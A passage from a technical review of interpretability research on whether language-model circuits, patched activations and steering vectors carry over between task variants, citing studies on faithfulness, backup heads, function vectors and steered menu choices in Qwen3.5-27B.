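Fewer than a third of Rai and colleagues' pairs of circuits worked in both directions, and even a small change to a task could matter. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The overlap between circuits also fell as the objects' positions got further apart, from 0.60 or more for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth.

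The circuit a model uses for addition seems to depend on the length of the numbers. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, ranked the edges of the model gemma-2-2b by importance for 64 kinds of addition problem, with one to eight digits in each number. Sun then compared the rankings, which avoids having to decide which edges belong to a circuit. Linking problems whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five groups. Problems with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number, and swapping the two numbers sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. But the number of groups depends heavily on the cut-off, and a cut-off of 0.4 produces only one group.

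*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) examines how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. Wu and colleagues built 1,000 prompts from sentence templates and found a circuit for each prompt. The circuits formed two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. The researchers conclude that different templates activate different circuits. They argue that because the number of possible templates is unlimited, it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task or to predict what a fix will do on an unseen template.

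They also tested the circuit for each of two prompts on the other prompt. The first prompt, "The senators like to watch television shows and", needs a plural verb. The second, "The teachers the parent", needs a singular one, as in "The teachers the parent likes". The circuits have 712 and 754 edges but share only about 164, an overlap of 0.126.

| Difference in probability between right and wrong verb forms | First prompt | Second prompt |
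|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| The prompt's own circuit | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| The other prompt's circuit | 0.257 | −0.224 |

With the first prompt's circuit, the model favoured the wrong verb form on the second prompt. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that the circuit pushed the model in the wrong direction, which would be a serious problem for any fix based on it.

This does not quite follow from the numbers. The test starts from the activations for "The teachers the parents", which needs a plural verb, so the difference was probably negative before the circuit had any effect. Wu and colleagues do not report this starting value. If it was −0.3, the circuit pushed the model slightly in the right direction, and if it was −0.1, the circuit pushed the model in the wrong direction. In either case, the circuit failed to produce the right answer. The second prompt's circuit worked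 fairly well on the first prompt, although the two circuits share so few edges.

### Different edges, same computation

A model may compute the answer in the same way even when its circuits overlap little. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in which a model sees a random series of words, then sees the start of the series again and must give the next word. Four conditions each used words from a different frequency range in the models' training text, and a fifth mixed all four. The researchers ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

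In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from different word-frequency ranges had an average overlap of only 0.37. When Makou and colleagues repeated the search within one range, using new words, the overlap was 0.39. The repeated circuits also worked almost equally well on one another's test questions. Most of the difference in circuits therefore came from the search, not from word frequency.

Redundancy can explain this. Suppose a model has two routes to the answer, and either is enough. If ACDC tests the first route first, removing it changes little, so ACDC drops it and must then keep the second. If ACDC tests the second route first, it keeps the first. The two searches return different edges from the same model.

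To test whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions. They added the edges found in only one condition and measured how much accuracy improved:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{average improvement on the other conditions}}{\text{improvement on the edges' own condition}}$$

In Pythia-1.4b, the added edges improved accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and 73.3 on the other conditions, a transfer ratio of 0.97. Across the five models and a second task on verb agreement, the ratio ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Edges that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. This fits Desai and Pendharkar's finding that activations can carry over between circuits with little overlap.

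To check that the test does not always find high transfer, Makou and colleagues also trained ten small models on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt tells the model whether to copy a word from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table. Six models learned both rules and passed a check for separate components, in which ablating later attention heads damaged only copying and ablating later MLPs damaged only the memorised answers. In these models, circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule, and transfer fell to −0.06. The test can therefore detect two mechanisms that are almost completely separate, but it might still miss two that share most of their parts.

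### Shared parts and what they do

High overlap between circuits can also be misleading. Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on two-name prompts that mention Mary two or three times. The new circuits had the same components as the original, with edge overlap of 92% and 85% respectively. But the original circuit's faithfulness on these prompts was 1.29 and 2.59, meaning that it favoured Mary much more strongly than the full model did.

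The faithfulness test itself caused this result. It ablated every path outside the circuit, which left the second "John" as the only word that could reach the heads that detect repeated names. The circuit therefore always suppressed John, whereas the full model was also affected by Mary's repetition. Overlap and faithfulness gave opposite impressions of the same circuit, and neither was enough without knowing what the heads were doing.

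Feucht and colleagues provide such an account for the addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The 28 neurons form clusters that each compute the sum within a different cycle. A cycle of 2 shows whether the sum is odd or even, and a cycle of 10 gives its last digit. The researchers trained probes to read these cycles from plain sums, then used the probes to change the sum while the model solved problems about months, weekdays or hours. For "What is four months after March?", the original sum is 7, so changing it to 6 should change the answer from July to June. The changes shifted the answers as expected in all three tasks, although the researchers had to amplify the cycles tenfold.

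The researchers also copied activations from month questions into plain sums. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but after the transfer the model gave different numbers for them, as expected if the shared part holds an ordinary sum. These experiments are much stronger evidence of a common mechanism than an overlap score, because they changed a specific quantity and the researchers correctly predicted the new answers.

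### Components that many tasks need

Two tasks may also share components simply because the model needs those components for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this in five models on six tasks, including addition, logic, the two-name task and science questions. They ablated each task's circuit and measured the damage to that task and to the other five. They did this both for circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs and for circuits made of single neurons.

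| | Heads and MLPs | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loss of accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Share of one example's circuit that recurs in at least half of the task's examples (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |

Ablating the attention heads and MLPs in another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as ablating those in its own circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but few neurons recurred across examples. Changing whole components therefore risks affecting unrelated tasks, while changing only the neurons behind a few failures may miss other examples of the same task.

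In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of these were MLPs. Li and Subramani suggest that shared MLPs like these have general functions, such as storing knowledge or converting tokens into a usable form. They argue that earlier studies of overlap, including Merullo and colleagues' comparison of the name and colour tasks, did not rule out sharing of this general kind. Merullo and colleagues' successful repair is better evidence than overlap that the heads did similar work in both tasks.

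Small edits do risk spillover, but probably less than the experiment suggests. Switching off an MLP removes everything it does, whereas a ROME edit mainly changes its output for inputs similar to the one the edit targets. Li and Subramani also note that their results apply less directly to methods that change a direction in the activations, such as steering vectors.

### Backup components

Even when an edit targets the right component, self-repair may undo its effect. Removing a component changes the input to later components, and some of them then compensate for its absence.

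The best-studied example is again the two-name task in GPT-2 small. In the intact model, the correct name scores 2.57 points above the other. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) removed the three main mover heads, but the gap only fell to 2.29. Eight backup heads had increased their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68.

To check that the backups were responsible, the researchers removed the three heads again but kept the backups' outputs fixed at their values from the intact model. The gap then fell by a further 0.57 points. Removing the mover heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

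Backups are hard to find in advance because they do little until something else fails. Gong and colleagues therefore measure the effect of ablating each head twice, before and after removing a chosen set *S* of components:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ without } S \; - \; \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ in the intact model}$$

If ablating a head has an effect of 0.1 in the intact model and 0.8 after *S* is removed, its growth is 0.7, which suggests that it is a backup. An important head whose effect is 0.8 in both cases has zero growth. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by growth placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure for growth fell to 40%, so the backups were responding to the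 loss of *S* in particular.

The method is less reliable where the backups are not already known. In 12 further tests, growth agreed with the heads' measured contribution to self-repair in 11, but the average correlation was only about 0.12. In eight other models, adding the heads the method selected to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random heads, but in three of the eight it worked no better than adding other heads of the same type.

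Self-repair can undo an internal fix. If a researcher switches off a head that raises the score for "March", a backup may raise it again. The backup may respond to some wordings and not others, so the fix could hold on the original question and fail on a variant. Self-repair also makes it harder to test whether a variant uses the edited component, because performance may hardly change if a backup takes over when a researcher ablates that component. To detect the component's contribution, the researcher would have to hold the other components at their original outputs.

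### How much of the disagreement comes from the measure

Rai and colleagues' results conflict with Makou and colleagues' partly because the two groups define success differently. Rai and colleagues record a failure whenever faithfulness drops by more than chance variation in the test questions can explain. Makou and colleagues report how much of the benefit carries over. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits found on common words reached only 72% on rarer ones, which Makou and colleagues attribute to the rare-word circuits being larger. Under Rai and colleagues' rule, the same result would probably count as transfer in one direction only, which was their most common outcome.

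The two groups also measure performance differently. Rai and colleagues compute faithfulness from how strongly a circuit favours the right answer, whereas Makou and colleagues mostly count right answers. A circuit could therefore lose half its preference for the right answer, and half its faithfulness, without getting any questions wrong.

Other choices have even larger effects:

- **The search method.** Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with another method on the same tasks, and the two methods' circuits had an average overlap of only 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, when both came from EAP-IG.
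- **The level of detail.** Many studies keep all the outputs of every component in a circuit, not just the chosen edges. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 85 percentage points.
- **The size of the original effect.** Faithfulness divides by the full model's effect, so it can explode when that effect is tiny. If the full model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.05, faithfulness is 5, although the two differ by only 0.04. Wu and colleagues found that most of the extreme scores for single prompts arise in this way.

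Researchers still disagree about what low overlap means. Wu and colleagues treat it as evidence that a model uses different algorithms for different templates. Makou and colleagues show that this inference can fail, but they mostly varied the words of the prompt rather than its structure. A model may well use the same mechanism for rare and common words but a different one for another sentence structure.

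The best evidence for separate mechanisms comes from the seven pairs in Rai and colleagues' study whose circuits failed in both directions. Their median overlap was 0.45, close to the 0.54 for pairs whose circuits worked in both directions, so overlap alone would not have identified the failing pairs.

A circuit can have high faithfulness on two versions of a task even when the versions don't share a mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on a mixture of addition and box questions, and the one they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The search on the mixture had combined two mechanisms into one circuit. A researcher who finds a circuit on a varied set of prompts should therefore also find one for each kind of prompt and test it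 on the other kinds.

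## Moving activations from one task to another

Researchers can move an activation from one task into another, instead of comparing circuits, to see whether the computation transfers with it. Feucht and colleagues did this successfully with plain sums and month questions. Attempts with other tasks have had mixed results, and some apparent successes have simpler explanations.

### The design and its controls

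The researcher needs two questions that look alike but call for different operations. The donor question might be "What time is it two hours after five?", and the target question might be "What time is it two hours before five?". The researcher patches one component's activation from the donor into the target. If that activation determines whether the model adds or subtracts, the answer to the target question should change from three to seven.

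It is not enough for seven to become more likely. The activation may contain the answer itself or general features of the donor question. Quirke therefore compares the patch with four controls:

- a donor that asks for the same operation as the target but differs in its surface features, so that it has no new operation to transfer
- a donor that has the same answer as the target but requires a different operation
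- the target's own activation, which should change nothing
- a random change of the same size

Quirke also requires the patch to change which answer the model ranks first. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses a further control, patching the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit.

### Heads that repair one prompt but do not transfer

Quirke tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on five families of questions: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits (such as odd or even), dates, and clock times. For each model and family, Quirke looked for up to five attention heads whose removal hurt performance on that family much more than on the others. Probes on these heads' activations identified a question's family with 76% to 93% accuracy. This is a weak requirement for a head to meet, because the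 families were at least as easy to tell apart in randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

Clock times in Qwen looked promising. Switching off the five selected heads cut the probability of the right answer to about 15% of its former value (a drop of 1.875 in log-probability). The drop was no more than 0.486 in any other family. Restoring the most important head's original activation in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it only where the model gives its answer repaired 6%. The head therefore seems to help the model process the question, which is when the model would have to choose between adding and subtracting.

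When Quirke moved this head's activation from an addition question to a subtraction question, the log-probability of the donor's answer rose by 1.209, making it about 3.4 times as likely. But a donor question with the same operation as the target raised it by 1.338, a factor of 3.8. Impossible answers and answers in the wrong format also became more likely, so the patch had moved general features of the question rather than the instruction to add.

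The other heads that repaired their own prompt did no better:

| Model and family | Damage repaired in the same prompt | Change in log-probability of the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 82% | +1.209 |
| Llama, digits | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison (one head) | 95% | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparison (another head) | 104% | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | 95% | +0.126 |

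For comparisons in Mistral, the patch narrowed the gap between the donor's answer and the right answer by 0.236, but the control narrowed it by 0.279.

Two of these heads, the ones for clock times in Qwen and digits in Llama, are in the first layer. A head there can read little besides the individual tokens, so it is unlikely to hold a finished decision about which operation to perform. Quirke also ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and family, mostly without confidence intervals. The choice of operation could be in the MLPs or spread over many heads, and these patches tested neither possibility.

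Quirke tried one intervention on the residual stream, using Qwen and problems such as (*a* + *b*) × *c*. A probe could easily detect whether the model was adding or subtracting inside the brackets. Pushing the activations towards the other operation never produced that operation's answer in 32 attempts each way, so the true success rate is probably below 11%. In one direction the push hardly affected the output, so that half of the result is less informative.

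### Function vectors

Some activations do carry a task into a new prompt. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models lists of word pairs such as "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", from which a model can infer that it should give the opposite. They averaged each attention head's output over many such lists. Then they shuffled the answers in the lists so the model could no longer infer the task, and inserted one head's average output at a time to see which heads made the right answer more likely.

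The function vector for a task *t* is the sum of the average outputs of the best heads:

$$v_t = \sum_{j \in A} \bar a_j^{\,t}$$

Here *A* is the set of selected heads and *ā* is a head's average output on the task. In GPT-J, *A* contains 10 of 448 heads.

Todd and colleagues added these vectors to prompts that contained only a single word. Across six tasks, including opposites, past tenses and capital cities, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and the largest Llama 2 model's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. When they changed the layout of the prompt in 20 ways, GPT-J's accuracy still rose from 6.2% to 40.0%. They tested only words that the model got right when given ten correct examples, so the figures measure how often the vector can trigger an ability the model already has.

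A single-word prompt does not specify a task, so the vector only has to supply one. Quirke found that a function vector for comparing numbers raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt did not specify the comparison, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite one. Quirke also trained three copies of a very small transformer to add and subtract. In one copy, a patch overrode the instruction in the prompt 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best control. The other two copies had not formed a strong, compact signal for the operation, so Quirke could not use them to test whether the method would detect one. Quirke therefore does not conclude from the failed head patches that the larger models lack a transferable signal.

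Adding a vector can sometimes override the prompt in larger models too. When Todd and colleagues added the vector for opposites to GPT-J's activations as it processed "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", the model gave the opposite 53% of the time, up from 2% without the vector.

Correcting a mistake is usually more like overriding something the model is already computing than filling a gap. The high success rates on open prompts therefore probably overstate how well a transferred activation would correct a mistake.

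### Heads that drive a task and heads that represent it

A function vector also contains information about the format of the prompts it came from. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) examined seven relations, such as opposites and cause and effect, in four Llama and Qwen models. They presented each relation as English word pairs, as word pairs involving French or Spanish, and as English multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, function vectors from word pairs were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice questions, meaning they pointed in almost unrelated directions.

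The researchers then looked for heads that represent a relation in the same way in every format. For each head, they compared its outputs on all pairs of 1,050 prompts to check whether they were more alike when two prompts shared a relation, whatever their format. They call the sum of the best heads' outputs a concept vector. Most of these heads were not the ones that cause the model to perform the task. The top 20 heads of each kind had between zero and four in common, depending on the model.

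To compare the two kinds of vector, Opiełka and colleagues used prompts that mixed examples of opposites with examples of translation into French. Given the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B started a French translation with a probability of 49% and answered "sweet" with a probability of 2%. They then added vectors for opposites, taken from each format:

| Format the vector came from | Largest increase with the function vector | Largest increase with the concept vector |
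|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", 56 points | "sweet", 49 points |
| French word pairs | "su", the start of a French word, 31 points | "sweet", 54 points |
| English multiple choice | an opening bracket, 53 points | "sweet", 35 points |

The function vector from multiple-choice questions mainly made the model start a multiple-choice answer. The concept vector pushed the model towards the right word every time, although its effects were generally smaller across relations and models. It also had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. Concept vectors seem able to strengthen a relation already active in the model, but not to start the task.

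The usual way to choose where to make a fix is to pick the components with the largest effect on the failing task, which tends to find heads whose signal is tied to the format. Even when Opiełka and colleagues patched activations from one format into another, the search selected the function-vector heads rather than the concept heads. The function-vector heads therefore have some effect across formats, but a vector taken from one format may also carry information about that format.

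How well activations transfer between formats also varies by task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) patched activations between differently worded templates for the same task. On average, this recovered only 10% to 30% of the effect, but it recovered the full effect for some tasks in several models and none of it for other tasks.

### Matching the operation in cyclic tasks

Desai and Pendharkar transferred activations between cyclic tasks whose circuits shared few neurons, and found that the operation mattered. They started with nine tasks, including weekdays, months, chess files and compass bearings, in which the model had to move one or two steps forwards or backwards. For the experiment, they kept the seven tasks on which Qwen2.5-7B did well enough.

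Suppose the target question asks for the day after Wednesday and the donor task is months. Desai and Pendharkar switched off the month circuit's neurons, then gave them their activations from a month question that started at a similar point in its cycle, such as April. The restoration score is

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{ablated}}}{M_{\text{full}} - M_{\text{ablated}}}$$

where *M* is the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one. If switching off the neurons cuts the lead from 4 to 1 and the patch brings it back to 3, the score is 0.67.

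Across 42 pairs of tasks, donors that moved the same number of steps in the same direction as the target scored 0.651 higher than donors that made a different move (95% confidence interval 0.474 to 0.838).

The advantage was much smaller, at 0.252, when Desai and Pendharkar compared matching donors with the average of three controls: the donor with a different move, a donor from the opposite side of the cycle, and a patch to random neurons. If both averages cover the same cases, matching donors beat the last two controls by only about 0.05 on average. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the wrong move does harm than that the particular neurons in the circuit are needed. Only three of the seven circuits met the researchers' own standard for reproducing the model's behaviour on new prompts.

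Desai and Pendharkar also tried to predict which pairs would transfer best. They estimated how each circuit moves points around its circle and scored how similar these movements were between tasks. The score's correlation with the strength of the transfer was only 0.031, so it was useless as a predictor. The differences between operations may not matter much once the number of steps is right, or the score may measure them badly.

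These results don't contradict Quirke's. The weekday question required moving one step forwards, and the matching donor supplied that same operation, so the patch only had to replace what the researchers had removed by ablation. The model had answered every question correctly before the ablation. When a model makes a mistake on its own, the cause may be somewhere else, and Desai and Pendharkar leave open whether a mismatch of operations explains such mistakes.

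### A carry that researchers can read but not control

Addition on paper has a well-defined intermediate value, the carry. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tried to change the carry inside checkpoints from two training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct as they wrote out their calculations.

The sums 27 + 35 and 21 + 31 both end in 2, but only the first carries a 1 into the tens column. If a patch from the second sum removes the carry from the first, the model should answer 52 instead of 62. Dalton used longer numbers and counted a patch as successful only if the model gave exactly the answer that the changed carry implies.

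At the end of the prompt, probes could tell whether a column would receive a carry with an accuracy of 71% at the earlier training stage and 74% at the later one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common case. Two-thirds of the way through the written calculation, they were hardly better than guessing. Dalton then tried to change the carry in three ways:

- **Moving the activation along the probe's direction.** This had no more effect on the answer than moving it the same distance in random directions.
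- **Learning which part of the activation to swap.** Dalton trained this intervention on 1,024 pairs of sums. It ended up swapping about half of the activation, but gave the predicted answer in only 1.6% of 64 new pairs at the earlier stage and 12.5% at the later one.
- **Replacing the whole activation at one layer.** Dalton did this for the eight tokens before the relevant column, and the model never gave the predicted answer in 64 pairs.

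Replacing the activation made the expected digit slightly more likely in another 15 pairs, where the model had worked through the sums in its own way. Dalton treats this result as exploratory because the method had already failed on the controlled problems.

The carry may be spread over more tokens and layers than the patches covered, or the model may represent it in a form that these methods cannot isolate. The model may also be able to reread "carry the 1" in its written calculation, in which case it may not depend on the activation that the researcher changed. In the fully trained model, blocking attention to the step that used a carry did little more damage than blocking attention to a random step. Blocking attention to both that step and the previous one, where the model had worked out the carry, did more damage than blocking attention to a random pair of steps.

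### Patches that use a different path

A patch can also produce the right answer in a way that the model normally wouldn't. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that replace an activation along only one direction and leave the rest alone. They illustrate the problem with a tiny network that copies its input *x* to its output through three internal units:

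$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

The input affects the output only through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always zero, although a nonzero value could change the output.

We now run the network on 1 and patch in the activation from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The internal values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the intended output even though the third unit still holds a 1. It takes the difference between the inputs from the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, and writes it into the second, which is normally inactive.

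Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the two-name task. They used training to search for a direction that encodes which name comes first, once in an MLP layer that contributes little to the task and once in the residual stream. They measured what percentage of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

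| Part of the activation replaced | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that later steps ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches worked. In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the activation that normally has no influence, and replacing the whole activation did not help at all. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

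They also show that when ROME, a knowledge-editing method, changes a fact by editing layers where the model does not seem to store it, the edit can work by opening a silent path of this kind. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the researcher has found where the fact is stored.

Some of the researchers who developed the search method disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) point out that the third unit of the tiny network, which everyone agrees is the real path, also fails the test. If one removes the part of that unit's direction that doesn't affect the output, the patch moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. In their view, activations naturally vary in ways that don't affect later steps, and a direction that includes some of this variation is not an illusion.

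Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak, because the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream patch. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components usually share such a task, so one that removes almost half of the model's preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Wu and colleagues' criticism of a further experiment, on facts, is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only make the model output one particular answer.

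The reply shows that removing the ignored part is not a reliable test by itself. It does not explain why the whole-activation patch failed in the MLP layer, because that result doesn't depend on how a direction is divided. When evaluating a proposed fix, it makes sense to compare a narrow patch with a patch to the whole component, and to test both on items that weren't used to find the direction. A fix that relies on a silent path may still work on such items, as the MLP direction did to some extent with new names and sentences, but it does not correct the original computation.

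Even a patch that uses the normal path may have a different effect when other components change. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) measures this for two heads in the two-name circuit, an inhibition head and a mover head. Let *Y*(*u*, *v*) be the model's preference for the right name when the first head outputs *u* and the second outputs *v*, with 0 standing for a head's original output. The measure is

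$$T = [Y(u,v) - Y(u,0)] - [Y(0,v) - Y(0,0)]$$

If changing the mover head lowers the preference by 1 in the original model but by only 0.4 after a change to the inhibition head, then *T* is 0.6. A task variant can put the inhibition head in a different state without any intervention, so a repair to the mover head that works on the original question may be too weak or too strong on the variant.

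## Steering: changing an answer without changing what the model works from

Researchers compute a steering vector once from examples and can then add it to the model's activations on any question. This makes steering a more practical fix than activation patching, which needs a run of the model that already contains the right value. Researchers also use steering against harmful behaviour. But a vector that only pushes the model towards an answer can look the same as one that corrects the information behind the answer.

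### How researchers make a steering vector

The simplest method subtracts one average from another:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i^{+}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i^{-})$$

Here *h*(*x*) is the activation at a chosen layer and token, the *x*⁺ are examples of the wanted behaviour, and the *x*⁻ are examples of the unwanted behaviour. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) traces steering vectors to Subramani et al. (2022) and this use of contrasting prompts to Panickssery et al. (2024). The vector contains everything that differs on average between the two sets. If the wanted examples tend to be longer, for instance, the vector will include whatever the model computes about length.

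The other method is to train the vector. Researchers freeze the model's weights, start with a vector δ of zeros, and use gradient descent to make the right answers *y* more likely:

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i;\, h+\delta), \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert \le R$$

The limit *R* stops the vector from growing too long.

Success on the training questions is weak evidence of a repair because this formula rewards only the answer. A vector may have thousands of adjustable numbers but be trained on only a handful of questions, so many different vectors will fit. On the August question, a vector could do equally well in training by correcting the model's representation of whether the count has passed December or by only raising the score of "February". Averaged vectors have a milder form of the same problem, since researchers usually pick the layer and strength that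 produce the wanted answer most often.

### Early doubts about reliability

Researchers noticed some time ago that steering works unevenly. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a survey of ways to adapt models, describes averaged vectors as reliable on prompts like those used to make them. For other prompts, it cites a 2024 study by Tan et al. in which results depended on the concept being steered.

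In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Two of these were function vectors and a related method, task vectors, which copies the whole activation at one layer from a prompt with worked examples into a new prompt. They tried both on 11 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms or capital cities, and compared the results with each model's accuracy when given five examples.

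| Share of model and task combinations that reached | Half of the five-example accuracy | 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, original settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% |

These figures are on the high side because the researchers took the best score across all layers and settings. The third method, DoLa, compares the last layer's predictions with an earlier layer's to favour true answers. It helped Pythia and the Llama 1 model its inventors had studied, but made little difference to most of the others or slightly harmed them.

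That study tested whether a method works on a new model. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) bears on whether one vector carries over to a variant of its task. It found that the intended effect often persists when the prompt is in another language, but the side effects tend to get worse. Of 13 ways of steering Gemma-2-2B, including prompting, 11 damaged instruction-following more in the new language and 9 damaged fluency more.

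Carry-over is also hard to predict from the vectors themselves. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studied vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning acknowledge a hint. In Gemma-3 12B, one vector worked on other sets of questions although it pointed in a different direction from the vectors made from those sets. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the vectors from different sets were moderately similar but had no effect.

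### Choosing the right option for the wrong reason

To find out whether a vector changes the information a model works from, researchers need a task in which one piece of information affects several answers. Sun and Kazakov (2026) built such tasks for Qwen3.5-27B in *From Target Selection to Condition Reuse*.

In the permission tasks, the conversation first lists the permissions a user profile grants. It later presents a menu of eight options, each with an identifier, a cost and a list of required permissions. An option is eligible if the profile grants every permission it requires, and the model must call a tool with the identifier of the cheapest eligible option. The time tasks work the same way, except that an option is eligible only if it leaves enough time after an arrival.

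Sun and Kazakov call each set of facts a world, and each world has two possible conditions, A and B. The conversation states A, and the vector is meant to make the model act as if the conversation had stated B. The model therefore isn't making a mistake before steering. The experiment tests whether steering can change a condition, which many repairs would have to do.

Sun and Kazakov trained a separate vector of 5,120 numbers for each case, using eight menus and rewarding only the identifier of the right option. They added the vector once, at a token in the earlier conversation, before the model saw any menu. That token had only three of the model's 64 layers left to pass through. They used 32 fresh worlds and trained vectors in both directions, from A to B and from B to A. They tested each vector on two of the menus it was trained on, for a total of 128 familiar menus.

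The results below are for one of their two training sets:

| Correct under condition B, out of 128 | No vector | With the vector | B stated in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing from a familiar menu | 35 | 119 | 65 |
| Choosing after the facts are rearranged | 37 | 30 | 65 |
| Judging whether an option is eligible | 24 | 24 | 96 |

On familiar menus, the vector did much better than telling the model about the new condition. For the second row, Sun and Kazakov kept a menu's identifiers in place but gave them the costs and permissions from another training menu. The vector had been trained on all of these identifiers and facts, but in other combinations. The gain disappeared. In 33 cases, the model chose the option that had been correct in training, up from 6 without the vector. That option was always wrong on the rearranged menu, and in 16 of the 33 cases it was ineligible.

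In one permission case, the right choice in training was option *r*, which cost 24 and needed two permissions that B grants. After the rearrangement, *r* cost 41 and needed two permissions that B does not grant. The cheapest eligible option was now *s*, at 78, but the model still chose *r*.

Poor training does not explain the failure, which persisted among the 44 of 64 vectors that produced the right choice on all eight training menus. With these 44 vectors, correct choices on rearranged menus fell from 37 to 25 out of 88, and choices of the old answer rose from 4 to 24.

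In an earlier round with 16 other worlds, when only the order of the options changed, the model chose correctly on 48 of 64 menus with the vector and 18 without it. When the options got new identifiers, it chose correctly on 14 with or without the vector. The vectors seem to have made the model more likely to choose particular identifiers, whatever those identifiers stood for.

### Asking about the condition directly

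The eligibility questions test more directly whether the model was using condition B. Each question started from a saved copy of the model's state after the vector had acted, so the model's menu choice was not part of its input. On the familiar menus, its answers were token-for-token identical to those it gave without the vector.

For example, one option cost 33 and needed two permissions, of which profile A grants one and profile B grants both. With the vector, the model chose this option, as it should under profile B. But when the researchers asked separately whether the option was eligible, the model said no. It answered that question correctly when the text stated profile B.

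The model's trouble does not seem to come simply from having to produce a different kind of output. When Sun and Kazakov tried several formats for the menu task, the vectors still improved the choices by 57 to 63 percentage points. But on yes-or-no questions about whether an option was the cheapest eligible one, which is the same problem as choosing it, accuracy changed by between −1.2 and 0 points. These vectors therefore carried over more easily to a new output format than to a new combination of familiar facts, even though the new format might seem the larger change.

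The yes-or-no version was itself hard. Even when the conversation had stated B from the start, the model identified the right option only about a third of the time. Sun and Kazakov therefore looked for cases in which the unsteered model answered all eight yes-or-no questions correctly under each condition, while the steered model chose correctly in every format but got all eight questions wrong under B. They found 27. Because they selected these cases by outcome, including the wrong answers, the cases show that the gap can occur when the model is able to answer, but not how often it occurs.

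### Replacing the stored history

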